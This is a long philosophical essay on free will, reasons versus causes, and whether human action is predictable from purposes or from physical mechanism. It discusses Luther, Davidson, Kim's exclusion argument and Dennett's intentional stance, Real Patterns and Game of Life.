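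A compatibilist who quotes the eclipse passage therefore has to accept this two-level metaphysics or find a substitute for it. Some later philosophers have tried to use two standpoints that a person can take towards the same action instead. One problem with the metaphysics is that Kant could not explain why anyone adopts one supreme maxim over another, since any ground for adopting it would have to be a further maxim. Hobart asked much the same question of those who believe in a self behind the character.

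It is also hard to see how a choice outside time could change. Yet Kant insisted that a bad person can become good by "a single unchangeable decision", which other people see only as a gradual improvement in his conduct. He also held that every wrong action is a fresh use of freedom, and that we should judge the person as if he had come to it straight from innocence. So even a person with a supreme maxim still makes his later choices freely.

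### "I can do no other"

In 1521, when the authorities told Martin Luther to renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, he is supposed to have replied, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett thought that even if this were literally true, and Luther's conscience had made it impossible for him to recant, we would still hold him responsible for standing firm.

Matheson (2017), in *Alternative Possibilities, Volitional Necessities, and Character Setting*, sets out the argument that responsibility does not require the power to do otherwise. Its premise is that people are responsible for some actions that their own values make unavoidable, which they could not be if responsibility required that power. Dennett also used himself as an example, saying that he could not torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. He granted that he probably would if space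 pirates threatened to destroy the world unless he did. This does not undermine his example, because libertarians say that a free person must be able to act differently in exactly the same situation, and the pirates change the situation.

Matheson takes the term "volitional necessity" for such cases from Harry Frankfurt. Like Luther, the unwilling addict may be unable to do otherwise, and a friend could predict either man's actions from what he wants. The difference is that Luther wants his conscience to move him, while the addict wishes that his craving did not.

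The British philosopher Bernard Williams described something similar from the deliberator's point of view. In what he called practical necessity, a person thinks through her reasons and concludes that she must do one thing or cannot do another. Williams held that these limits reveal her character as much as the choices she makes within them. The limits should also be easier to predict than the choices. They resemble the options that Bratman's plans exclude, but they are harder to remove. Bratman could have taken the limousine by cancelling his appointment, but Luther's limit did not depend on a plan he could cancel.

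*Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* argues that people do not regard this kind of incapacity as a defect, and that it seems to add weight to a decision. This fits Mill's remark that people may take a friend's doubts about their conduct as an insult. But a sincere "I could never do that" can be false. In the Gospels, Peter tells Jesus that he will never disown him, then does so three times before morning, so anyone who had relied on his word would have been wrong all three times for the same reason.

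Some libertarians, including Peter van Inwagen and Robert Kane, reply that Luther was responsible because free choices earlier in his life had set his character. Campbell had said much the same about people whose settled character makes them act well. Matheson argues that this reply fails. It would also, awkwardly, require us to know how Luther acquired his conscience before we could credit him for following it.

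In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that Luther could have recanted by abandoning his values, but was not prepared to abandon them. List also gives an everyday example from his own life. He dislikes alcohol and always orders something else at restaurants. His friends can predict this, but he thinks that he still faces a choice each time and that it is up to him.

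Dennett and List would have made the same prediction about Luther, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what he could have done. He could have recanted if we let his values vary, but not if we hold them fixed. We use "can" in both ways in everyday speech. A man who says he can't come to dinner because he promised to help his daughter does not mean that he is unable to walk to the restaurant. Saying that Luther was not prepared to abandon his values does not answer Campbell's question of whether he could have chosen differently with everything exactly as it was. List relies on a more general theory of free will to answer it.

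### What does a purpose leave open?

The theologian and philosopher Austin Farrer gave the Gifford lectures at Edinburgh in 1956–57. According to the summary in the Gifford Archives' *The Freedom of Will*, he thought deciding involves more than accepting or rejecting an available option. Choosing well often requires a series of decisions in light of the morally relevant facts, and the person has to invent what to do. Farrer concluded that choice cannot be deterministic, because a free will creates the choice.

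The honest doctor illustrates his point. Her resolution settles that she will not falsify the record, but not whether she will report the administrator or offer to add a dated note explaining why the diagnosis came late. Her colleague may foresee the refusal and still be surprised by the note. Sometimes a person has to work out what her purpose requires. The woman who has sworn off drink may have to decide whether a sherry trifle counts, which she may never have considered when she made her resolution.

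Bratman could agree with all of this, since he thought people make partial plans and fill them in as they go. We can often predict the outline of what someone will do from their purposes, but not the details. But Farrer's conclusion about determinism does not follow, because an idea that surprises everyone, including the person who has it, may still have had causes that made it inevitable.

Jean-Paul Sartre doubted that a purpose could guarantee even the outline. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he argued that a person's actions express a fundamental project, or basic way of living. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Paul Sartre* explains that this project comes from a spontaneous original choice. One of Sartre's examples is a hiker who gives in to tiredness and throws down his pack. He could have walked on, but only by changing his whole way of relating to his body and the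 world. This is close to what List says about Luther, but Sartre insisted that a person can make such a change at any time, because nothing in the past compels him to continue with his project.

Sartre's best-known case is a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. In the retelling in That Which's *Sartre on Anguish*, the gambler stands in front of the gambling table and tries to rely on yesterday's resolution, but finds that it doesn't bind him and he has to decide again. Sartre called the awareness of this freedom anguish.

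*Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017) explicitly rejects what Sartre called "the total inefficacy of the past resolution". It argues that the rational pressure to stick to one's plans comes partly from what it takes to govern one's own life over time. Sartre might answer that the gambler still has to decide whether to respond to that pressure. For prediction, it matters more that the gambler is already at the table and has reopened the question. Because of his resolution, he may have spent the previous thirty evenings at home without thinking about cards.

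Being free to abandon a project at any moment also doesn't make someone likely to abandon it. The woman with the resolution could be free to drop it on each of the 50 occasions and still have a 95 per cent chance of keeping it all year. Sartre would have to hold that yesterday's resolution makes her no more likely to refuse today in order to undermine the forecast. He would then have as much trouble with the former drinker as Campbell had.

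Simone de Beauvoir explained such steadiness by arguing that a project gains influence and inertia the longer a person endorses it. On one reading, Sartre had come to agree with her by the end of the 1940s. If she was right, resolutions are most fragile when they are new, so we should be less confident that someone will stay sober tonight if they gave up drinking last week than if they gave it up years ago.

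## Are reasons a separate basis for prediction, or causes described another way?

De Beauvoir's talk of influence and inertia makes a resolution sound like a cause. Many philosophers in the 1950s would have called this a confusion. They held that giving someone's reason for an action makes sense of it, and that finding its cause is a different kind of inquiry. If they were right, the colleague who expects the honest doctor to refuse is relying on something that a brain scientist could not find with any scan.

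### Appropriate actions and actual ones

The philosopher William Dray made the best-known case for this separation in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Dray was attacking Carl Hempel's view that historians explain an event by showing that it was to be expected given earlier conditions and general laws. He pointed out that historians rarely have such laws. A historian who wants to explain why a general retreated reconstructs the general's calculation: what he thought the enemy would do, what he hoped to save, and which alternatives he saw. The explanation succeeds when readers can see that retreating was the appropriate thing to do from his point of view.

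Dray thought such explanations rest on principles of the form "in a situation like this, the thing to do is *x*". If another general stands and fights in the same situation, he refutes the law that generals in that situation retreat, but not the principle that retreating is the thing to do, because he may have made a mistake.

Hempel replied in the early 1960s that this is exactly why the principle cannot explain what happened. Suppose we know that the doctor values true records and that the administrator wants a false one, and we agree that the appropriate thing for her to do is refuse. It follows that she ought to refuse, given her values. It does not follow that she will, since people often fail to do the appropriate thing. Hempel required an explanation to give good grounds for believing that the event occurred, and he thought a rational explanation could do so only in this form:

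1. The agent was in a situation of type C.
2. The agent was rational at the time.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent does *x*.

Therefore, the agent did *x*.

Changing the tense of the argument gives the colleague's forecast. The third premise now describes what rational agents do, whereas Dray's principle was a recommendation about what to do. The second premise applies that description to this doctor.

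Hempel understood rationality here as a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. To call the doctor rational is to say that she tends to act in ways that suit her aims and beliefs, over a wide range of circumstances. This is an empirical claim, and fatigue or fear can make it false. The colleague's evidence for the second premise is how she has behaved in other situations. Without it he can say only what a rational person in her position would do. (Isaac Levi, who treats the principles of rationality as norms for people who are deliberating, also denies that they are laws of behaviour.)

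Dray could answer that historians already know the general retreated and want only to understand why. That is a fair defence of his account of history, but it does not help a forecaster, who does not yet know what will happen.

A better objection to Hempel is that his second premise is not entirely separate from the first. Donald Davidson argued that someone whose conduct never fitted her supposed beliefs and desires would not have them. So when the colleague credits the doctor with values and beliefs, he has already assumed that she is broadly rational, though he still has to find out whether she is thinking clearly this afternoon.

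### Blanshard on thought guided by logic

The Yale philosopher Brand Blanshard wanted reasons to govern thought while remaining part of a causal order. He presented his view at a 1957 conference in New York, and Hook (1958) edited the proceedings as *Determinism and Freedom in the Age of Modern Science*. Blanshard was a determinist, but he said he would give up determinism at once if it implied that people are mechanisms. He thought that different kinds of causes operate in the mind, and that only some resemble the causes that move billiard balls.

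He asked his audience to imagine someone who works out that a regular solid with square faces must have eight corners. The natural explanation for why this person thought of eight is that the first property entails the second. A child who counts the corners of a sugar lump also gets eight, but not by inference. Similarly, a composer might add a certain bar because the theme seemed to demand it. If he asks himself why he added it, he will not answer that it has always followed the preceding bars in his experience, since he may never have thought of those bars before.

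Blanshard concluded that a logical relation can itself help to determine what a person thinks next. The relation is timeless and thinking takes time, but he saw no reason why a timeless relation could not be a condition of a thought. He made the same claim about morality. In his view, a person who tells the truth because he sees that goodness requires it is controlled by an ideal, and is free because he wants to be controlled that way. Blanshard held that determinism is true in both cases, but that habit and association have less influence and something better, logic or a moral ideal, has more.

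On this view, a geometry teacher can predict what a competent pupil will conclude by working out what follows from the premises. She need not know anything about his brain, or even whether he has seen the problem before. But the view has trouble explaining why a pupil gets it wrong. Hempel, who commented on Blanshard's paper in Hook's volume, argued that if timeless logical relations and ideals influenced everyone, nobody would make a mathematical error or act immorally. People differ in their disposition to follow the ideal. To explain why George Washington owned up about the cherry tree, we need only his disposition to act honestly, not a further force exerted by honesty itself.

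Blanshard's evidence was also weak, because it came from introspection and people can be wrong about what moved them. He thought anyone could verify by introspection that logical necessity was guiding their thoughts. Hempel gave the example of a timid man who gets up to make a speech because a hypnotist has told him to, and who sincerely reports that he chose to do so.

We can keep much of Blanshard's distinction by treating it as a difference between two dispositions. Suppose one pupil tends to repeat answers that have worked before, while another tends to follow a proof to its conclusion. Their teacher may not be able to tell them apart until she sets an unfamiliar problem. She can then predict the second pupil's answer, but she has little idea what the first will write. Hempel insisted that dispositions of this kind need not be physical or chemical, so Blanshard could have accepted the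 correction without regarding people as machines.

### Davidson's two steps

Davidson took the first of his two steps in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), which defines a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind together with a belief that one's action is of that kind. The doctor, for example, wants to keep records true and believes that refusing will do so. Davidson's argument that reasons are causes starts from the fact that people often have a reason but do not act on it. Suppose the doctor also detests the administrator and would enjoy thwarting him. Honesty and spite then both give her a reason to refuse, but she may have refused only because of her honesty. Davidson challenged his opponents to say what this "because" means if it does not mean that her honesty caused the refusal.

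A forecaster needs to know which reason the doctor acted on. If it was spite, the doctor may well comply when a more likeable administrator makes the same request. Dray's method can show that refusing made sense for either reason, but not which one led the doctor to refuse.

One common objection to treating reasons as causes was that a cause must fall under a law, and nobody knows of a law that connects wanting to keep records true with refusing to sign things. Davidson replied with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be silly to look for a law that connects the events by the newspaper pages they appear on. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in quite different words.

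Davidson's second step came in *Mental Events* (1970), where he defended three claims that seem inconsistent:

1. Mental events cause physical events, and physical events cause mental ones.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict laws connect events under their mental descriptions with events under their physical descriptions.

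He reconciled them by concluding that every mental event that causes a physical event is itself a physical event. The doctor's decision to refuse is an event in her brain. A strict law may cover that event if we describe it as neurons firing, but no strict law covers it if we describe it as "deciding to refuse".

Davidson defended the third claim by describing how we find out what people think. Suppose the colleague discovers that the doctor has altered the record. He may decide that she is less honest than he thought, or he may conclude that she believed the original entry was wrong, because this makes better sense of everything else he knows about her. Whenever we attribute beliefs and desires to someone, we adjust them to one another so that together they make the person reasonably coherent. A physicist measuring the voltage across a nerve cell does not have to meet this requirement. Davidson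 thought that concepts governed by such different standards could not be connected by an exceptionless law.

If he was right, a forecast from purpose can only become so precise. "Water boils at 100 degrees" has exceptions, but a physicist can remove many of them without leaving physics, by specifying the pressure and the purity of the water. "Honest doctors refuse to falsify records" also has exceptions. We can remove some of them in the same vocabulary, by adding that the doctor understands the request and that no patient's life depends on her agreeing. Others involve strokes, drugs and lack of sleep. To state exactly how much sedative would make her agree, we would have to describe her body, and we would then be predicting from mechanism. A forecast that mentions only beliefs and values will always need a clause such as "other things being equal".

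The colleague could still be right 99 times in 100, because Davidson's argument rules out only a guarantee and sets no other limit on accuracy. Geologists and biologists also lack strict laws. They rely on generalisations that mostly hold, and their forecasts fail when something from outside their subject interferes. We still count erosion as a cause, so the lack of strict laws does not show that reasons are not causes.

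### Malcolm's ladder

Norman Malcolm thought that reasons and neural causes compete. Watson (1982) printed his essay on the question, *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968), alongside a reply by Dennett in *Free Will*. Malcolm imagined a finished neurophysiology that could explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those caused by an external push or pull. Under its laws, whenever an organism with a certain structure is in a certain neural state, it makes a certain movement, and the laws would be stated without reference to what anyone wants.

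In Malcolm's example, the wind has blown a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. The everyday explanation relies on the principle that someone who wants his hat back, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something counts against it. He might fear heights or expect somebody to take the ladder away. Malcolm argued that this principle is true because of what "want" means. If nothing counted against climbing and the man stayed on the ground, he did not really want his hat. A law about neurons, by contrast, could always turn out to be false.

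Malcolm concluded that brain science could neither refute the everyday principle nor derive it from something deeper, but might show that it never applies to anybody. He reasoned that if the man's neural states completely account for his movements, the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not wanted his hat. In that case, he did not climb because he wanted it. Malcolm compared the climber to someone who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. That person did not open the door, even though he meant to.

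Even if Malcolm was right about the meaning of "want", no prediction follows from his principle alone. A forecaster must also judge that nothing counts against climbing, a claim about the man that may be false. The forecaster therefore runs the same risk as someone relying on Hempel's premise that the agent is rational.

The weak point in the argument is the claim that the man would have climbed the ladder even without wanting the hat. If his wanting the hat depends on the state of his brain, his brain would have been in a different state without the wish, and we have no reason to think that state would also have sent him up the ladder. Malcolm saw that someone who identified the wish with the neural state could say this. He rejected the identity as meaningless because he could not see what looking for an intention's location in the brain would involve. Two years later, Davidson inferred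 the identity from his claims about causes and laws, so he did not need to locate intentions in the brain.

Malcolm also argued that nobody can consistently assert his imagined theory, because asserting something is an intentional act, and if the theory is true there are no intentional acts. He did not conclude from this that the theory is false. In a postscript he admitted that he had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other, and he hoped his paper would provoke a convincing defence of their compatibility.

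### Dennett's reply

Dennett offered such a defence in *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973). He thought that philosophers had been misled by examples in which something has gone wrong. In one of his own, a man cannot or will not say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, which rules out both explanations. Such examples can wrongly suggest that a physical cause always rules out a reason.

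But the lesion rules out the other explanations because it would have silenced him whatever he believed or wanted, and nobody could have persuaded him to speak. Ordinary conduct also has physical causes, but they include information. A spoken argument vibrates the air, moves a listener's eardrums and changes her brain. Dennett therefore denied that if an action was caused, nobody could have argued the person out of it, since trying to do so would have changed the causes. If the administrator had shown the doctor proof that the original entry was a mistake, a different chain of events in her brain would have led her to correct it.

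For Dennett, it matters whether an input affects someone through the information it carries or by a short circuit that bypasses that information. If I creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!" in his ear, he will flinch at the noise, but he is not complying with my request.

Dennett also explained why the two kinds of forecast seem to be rivals. In his example, someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Dennett works it out on paper and says yes. The questioner replies that he knows it should, but he doubts that it will, because his wife designed it and she is no mathematician. To answer him, Dennett has to study her blueprints without assuming that the machine calculates correctly, since that is what he is checking. He does not thereby assume that it calculates incorrectly. Similarly, a physical forecast of the doctor's behaviour does not presuppose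 that she is rational, but this does not imply that she is irrational.

The questioner's "will it?" is also Hempel's question to Dray. We can work out what the calculator ought to display from arithmetic, but we need facts about the calculator to know whether it will.

Dennett conceded to those who fear mechanism that any finite mechanism, however much it was improved, would behave rigidly in some situation, and that human beings are no exception. His example was a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times. Having some such rigidity makes people imperfectly rational, which we already knew. A short mechanical explanation, like that of a knee jerk,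 shows that a movement was not an action, but Dennett saw no reason to draw the same conclusion from an explanation that filled twenty volumes.

He agreed with Malcolm that nobody can stop treating himself as a rational agent. But he denied that this counts against a complete physical explanation of human movement, since the two kinds of explanation can both be true.

Dennett deliberately set aside the question of whether a desire or an intention could be identical with a physical state. An explanation in terms of reasons and one in terms of neurons might both be true, yet the neurons alone might cause the behavior.

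### Kim's exclusion argument

Fred Dretske illustrated how this could happen with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had sung nonsense. Perhaps the doctor's decision is a brain event, as Davidson thought, and the fact that it is a decision to refuse affects her hand no more than the word's meaning affects the glass.

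Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes, and a particular pattern of neural firing, N, realises her intention to do so.

1. Her intention supervenes on her brain: it could not have been different without some physical difference.
2. Her intention is not identical with N, because other patterns of firing could have realised the same intention.
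3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For her arm's rising, that cause is N.
4. If N is sufficient for her arm's rising, no distinct property that supervenes on N also causes it.

Therefore, her intention does not cause her arm to rise.

The fourth premise is the exclusion principle, which Kim thought was virtually true by definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the argument the leading objection to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Kim's opponents can avoid his conclusion by rejecting the second premise and identifying the intention with a physical state, or by rejecting the third and allowing minds to interfere with physical processes, but many would rather do neither.

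List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth premise. They argue that a sufficient condition is not always a cause, because it may include irrelevant detail. They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's crimson color was sufficient to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon pecked because the target was red, and would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

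On their account, a cause has to make a difference to its effect. Write *I* for the intention to vote yes, *R* for the arm's rising, and □→ for "if this were so, that would be so". The intention makes a difference to the arm's rising if two conditions hold:

(i) *I* □→ *R*

(ii) not-*I* □→ not-*R*

List uses his own voting as an example. If he intended to vote yes in other, similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm, so the first condition holds. If he did not intend to vote yes, he would not raise his arm, so the second holds too.

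Unlike the intention, N meets only the first condition. Whenever N occurs in similar circumstances, the arm goes up. But if N had not occurred, the voter's brain would probably have been in a slightly different state that realised the same intention, and her arm would still have gone up. So her intention, rather than the exact pattern of firing, caused her arm to rise, even though that pattern was sufficient.

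List and Menzies also discuss experiments at Caltech in which Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so the exact sequence contains more detail than the prediction needs.

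On the difference-making account, the voter's intention does not always exclude N as a cause. If the slightest change in N would have left her arm on the table, N would pass the second condition as well, and both N and her intention would be causes. List and Menzies conclude that definition alone cannot settle whether a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one, because that depends on how sensitive the effect is to the details of the brain.

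### What can a defender of Kim still say?

A defender of Kim can use the monkey case, because the program predicted from average firing rates rather than from intentions. These rates are physical properties, and they ignore much the same detail as an intention does. The defender can therefore agree that N is too specific and propose the average rate as the cause. If the rate and the intention always occur together, the simplest explanation may be that they are one property, which is the identity that non-reductive physicalists wanted to avoid. Non-reductive physicalists can reply that creatures with very different brains might share the intention without sharing the firing rate, but this does not show that anything other than the firing rate moves the monkey's arm.

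Another problem is that an irrelevant detail can pass both conditions. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, imagines a pigeon trained like Yablo's, and experimenters who draw a disk at random from a box containing one crimson disk and one blue one. They draw the crimson disk, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So being crimson passes both conditions, although the shade is as irrelevant as before. N could likewise pass both conditions in the case of a hesitant voter who would not have formed the intention at all if N had not occurred.

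Jäger also objects to how List and Menzies choose the similar circumstances. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, the first condition is automatically true whenever the intention and the movement both occur. To prevent this, List and Menzies count some slightly different circumstances as being as close as the actual ones, but they do not say how different these may be. If they include one in which the chairman cancels the vote at the last moment, the intention fails the first condition.

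These objections do not restore Kim's conclusion. Jäger adds a requirement that, roughly, rules out causes with unnecessary detail. The disk's being crimson then does not count as a cause, because a disk of another shade of red would have had the same effect. His account keeps a version of the exclusion principle, but uses it to exclude the microscopic state, so some physical events have a higher-level cause and no microphysical one.

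Kim's defender does better to question whether causing is the same as making a difference. Suppose that an overbearing neighbour would have lifted the voter's arm if she had not raised it. Her arm would then have gone up whether or not she intended to vote yes, so her intention fails the second condition. Yet she plainly raised her own arm. Such cases suggest to some philosophers that a cause is whatever produces the effect, as one billiard ball produces motion in another, and that a backup which never acts is irrelevant. On this view, the firing neurons seem to produce the movement by themselves. Alyssa Ney has argued that facts about difference-making depend on facts about physical causation. Glynn (2013) defends the opposite view, that causation is fundamentally a matter of making a difference.

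The colleague can predict the doctor's refusal whichever view is right, since prediction needs only a reliable sign. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, though it does not cause one. But moving the needle by hand does not bring rain, whereas persuading the doctor that the original entry was wrong does change what she writes. This looks like good evidence that her beliefs are more than a sign of what she will do. Kim's defender will point out that we cannot change the doctor's mind without also changing her brain, while we can move the needle and leave the air pressure as it was.

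## What would a perfect physical predictor miss?

The brain scientist can predict the honest doctor's refusal without mentioning her honesty. Dennett thought such a scientist could predict every movement of everyone on Earth and still miss something about people. His argument starts from three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances.

### Three stances

A predictor who takes the physical stance finds out what state a thing is in and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. A predictor who takes the design stance ignores most of the physics and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if the clock is broken, and Dennett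 advised going back to the physical stance to predict what a clock full of liquid helium would do.

Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) introduced all three stances using the example of a chess-playing computer. Someone repairing the machine takes the physical stance, and someone redesigning it takes the design stance. Someone playing against it does best with the intentional stance, because even in 1971 the best programs were too complex for their designers to predict by working through the instructions.

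The intentional stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to observe.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

At the second step, the predictor assumes that most of the agent's beliefs are true. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves other beliefs that are true. For example, a man believes a lie because he knows a friend told it to him and that the friend is usually reliable. At the third step, the predictor starts with desires that need no further reason, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the agent thinks will help satisfy them. She assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers her estimate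 when the agent's behaviour gives her reason to.

The procedure works best when one option is clearly best, as in this chess position. White has a king on h1 and pawns on b3, f2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a4 and a pawn on h3. It is White's turn, and Black threatens checkmate by moving the rook to a1. The rook would then attack the whole bottom row, and the white king could not leave it because White's own pawn is on h2 and Black's pawn guards g2.

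White has five legal moves. She can move her king to g1, push the b-pawn one square, push the f-pawn one or two squares, or capture the rook with the b-pawn. After any move except the capture, Black mates at once. We can therefore predict the capture if White knows the rules, sees the threat and wants to avoid losing. We don't need to know whether White is a grandmaster, a bright child or a computer, whereas a physical predictor would need a separate calculation for each. Our prediction will be wrong if White has missed the threat or is letting her opponent win.

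Most chess positions are less clear. Dennett estimated that a typical position offers perhaps half a dozen reasonable moves, so someone using the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90 per cent of the legal moves but can't narrow the rest to one.

Dennett also considered whether the intentional stance works too easily. If we say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew what it would do, so attributing beliefs and desires to it did not help us predict it. With people, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. But this answer seems to make having beliefs depend on how well the observer can predict behaviour from physics.

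### The Martian and the bottle of wine

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who find us as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. They see Wall Street as a mass of particles and can predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to credit anyone with a belief. If we count as believers only because other people cannot predict us without attributing beliefs to us, then for the Martians we are not believers.

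Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern that exists whether or not they notice it. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. The market would have responded in the same way if he had dialled with his other hand or used different words, or if another broker had placed the order. Martians who do not see this do not understand what happened, much as someone does not understand an engine if he thinks that only one particular spark plug could make it run.

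Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling who are watching Mrs Gardner's kitchen when the telephone rings. She greets the caller as "dear" and asks whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle of alcoholic fluid in a paper bag.

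The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation. It has to work out, for example, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoid another vehicle, whose path the Martian has traced over hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows none of this. His success looks like magic to the Martian, which can't see how he knew that the person who got out of the car to buy the wine would get back in.

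Dennett compared this to the legend of a servant who flees from Death in Baghdad to Samarra, where Death had been expecting him. He thought fatalists were wrong but "almost right", because people's plans tend to succeed despite many small disturbances. If the nearest wine shop is shut, the caller will probably try another.

Dennett admitted a flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so it must already regard him as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. To avoid this, Dennett suggested that the Earthling might disguise himself as a Martian. He also argued that any beings who observe, predict and communicate must think of themselves as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians would have these concepts and merely fail to apply them to us.

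A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could calculate the Earthling's prediction too, and so would not be surprised to hear it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the prediction came true, given how little the Earthling knew about the traffic. But the Earthling had heard half of a telephone call, and the state of the caller's brain helped to produce both the call and the drive home. A Martian who traced both back to the caller would find the connection between the prediction and the arrival.

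### When is a pattern real?

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offered a stricter test for a pattern than whether an observer happens to see one. He printed several grids of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that the grid showed five black squares. He then added random noise, which changed some of the dots.

Someone can send a grid by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the five squares and listing the exceptions. Dennett borrowed a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, even if nobody ever finds one.

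Information theory tells us how much shorter. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, then an efficient code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits,

plus a few more to describe the squares. That is about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and 730 if a quarter of them are. If half of them are wrong, it is the full 900, and the pattern has gone.

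The same calculation applies to conduct. Suppose people have asked the doctor 900 times to alter a record and she has refused 891 times. "She refuses", together with a list of the exceptions, takes less than a tenth of the space of a complete list of her answers. A forecaster can drop the exceptions if he accepts being wrong about one time in a hundred.

How much error to accept depends on how much work it takes to avoid. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many exceptions. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and makes fewer mistakes, but works harder on each prediction. Jones may make just as much money by placing more bets. Dennett thought both patterns were real. He also accepted that a physical prediction beats one from the design stance, which beats one from the intentional stance, if the predictor can do the calculation.

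### Chess in the Game of Life

Dennett's main illustration was the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. This rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone can predict every later state with certainty by applying it repeatedly.

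Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four ticks, although no cell ever moves and the rule contains nothing about gliders. An "eater" can destroy a glider that runs into it and then repair itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can forecast quickly without working out each cell, though stray debris may make the forecasts wrong.

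Gliders and eaters can also serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. Dennett cited an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a computer could play chess against itself.

Suppose its game has reached the position described above, with White to move. A physical predictor would have to apply the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who has worked out which streams of gliders represent which chess moves can predict from the position that the stream for "pawn takes rook" will appear. She takes a small risk, since the program may play badly or debris may hit the machine. But she saves an enormous amount of work, and Dennett thought we save as much in ordinary life when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a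 brick at him.

The Life world is deterministic and nothing in it is hidden, so a full physical forecast is possible in principle. Someone who had that forecast could still discover the chess game in it.

### Are purposes real, or only useful?

Even if purposes are a convenient fiction for predictors who cannot do the physics, their predictive success needs explaining. Dennett compared belief and desire with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs. He wrote that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them. The intentional stance works because people's conduct has a regularity that astrologers' charts lack, and that regularity would exist even if every observer were a perfect physicist.

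Calling the regularity a purpose is a further claim. If we release a marble at the rim of a smooth bowl, we can predict that it will end up at the bottom without working out its exact path. A Martian who could only calculate the marble's position from one instant to the next might find this prediction as magical as the forecast about the wine. The marble has no wants, yet "the marble wants to reach the bottom" gives the right answer for almost any starting point, so it passes Dennett's test of a real pattern.

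The critical essay *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes, as a remedy, that we speak of beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Gravity and friction already unify everything the marble does. But the caller might drive to a second shop, borrow a bottle from a neighbour or ring home to apologise, and it is hard to see what physical description would cover all these actions and nothing else. They belong together because he wants wine for dinner and has learned that the first shop is shut.

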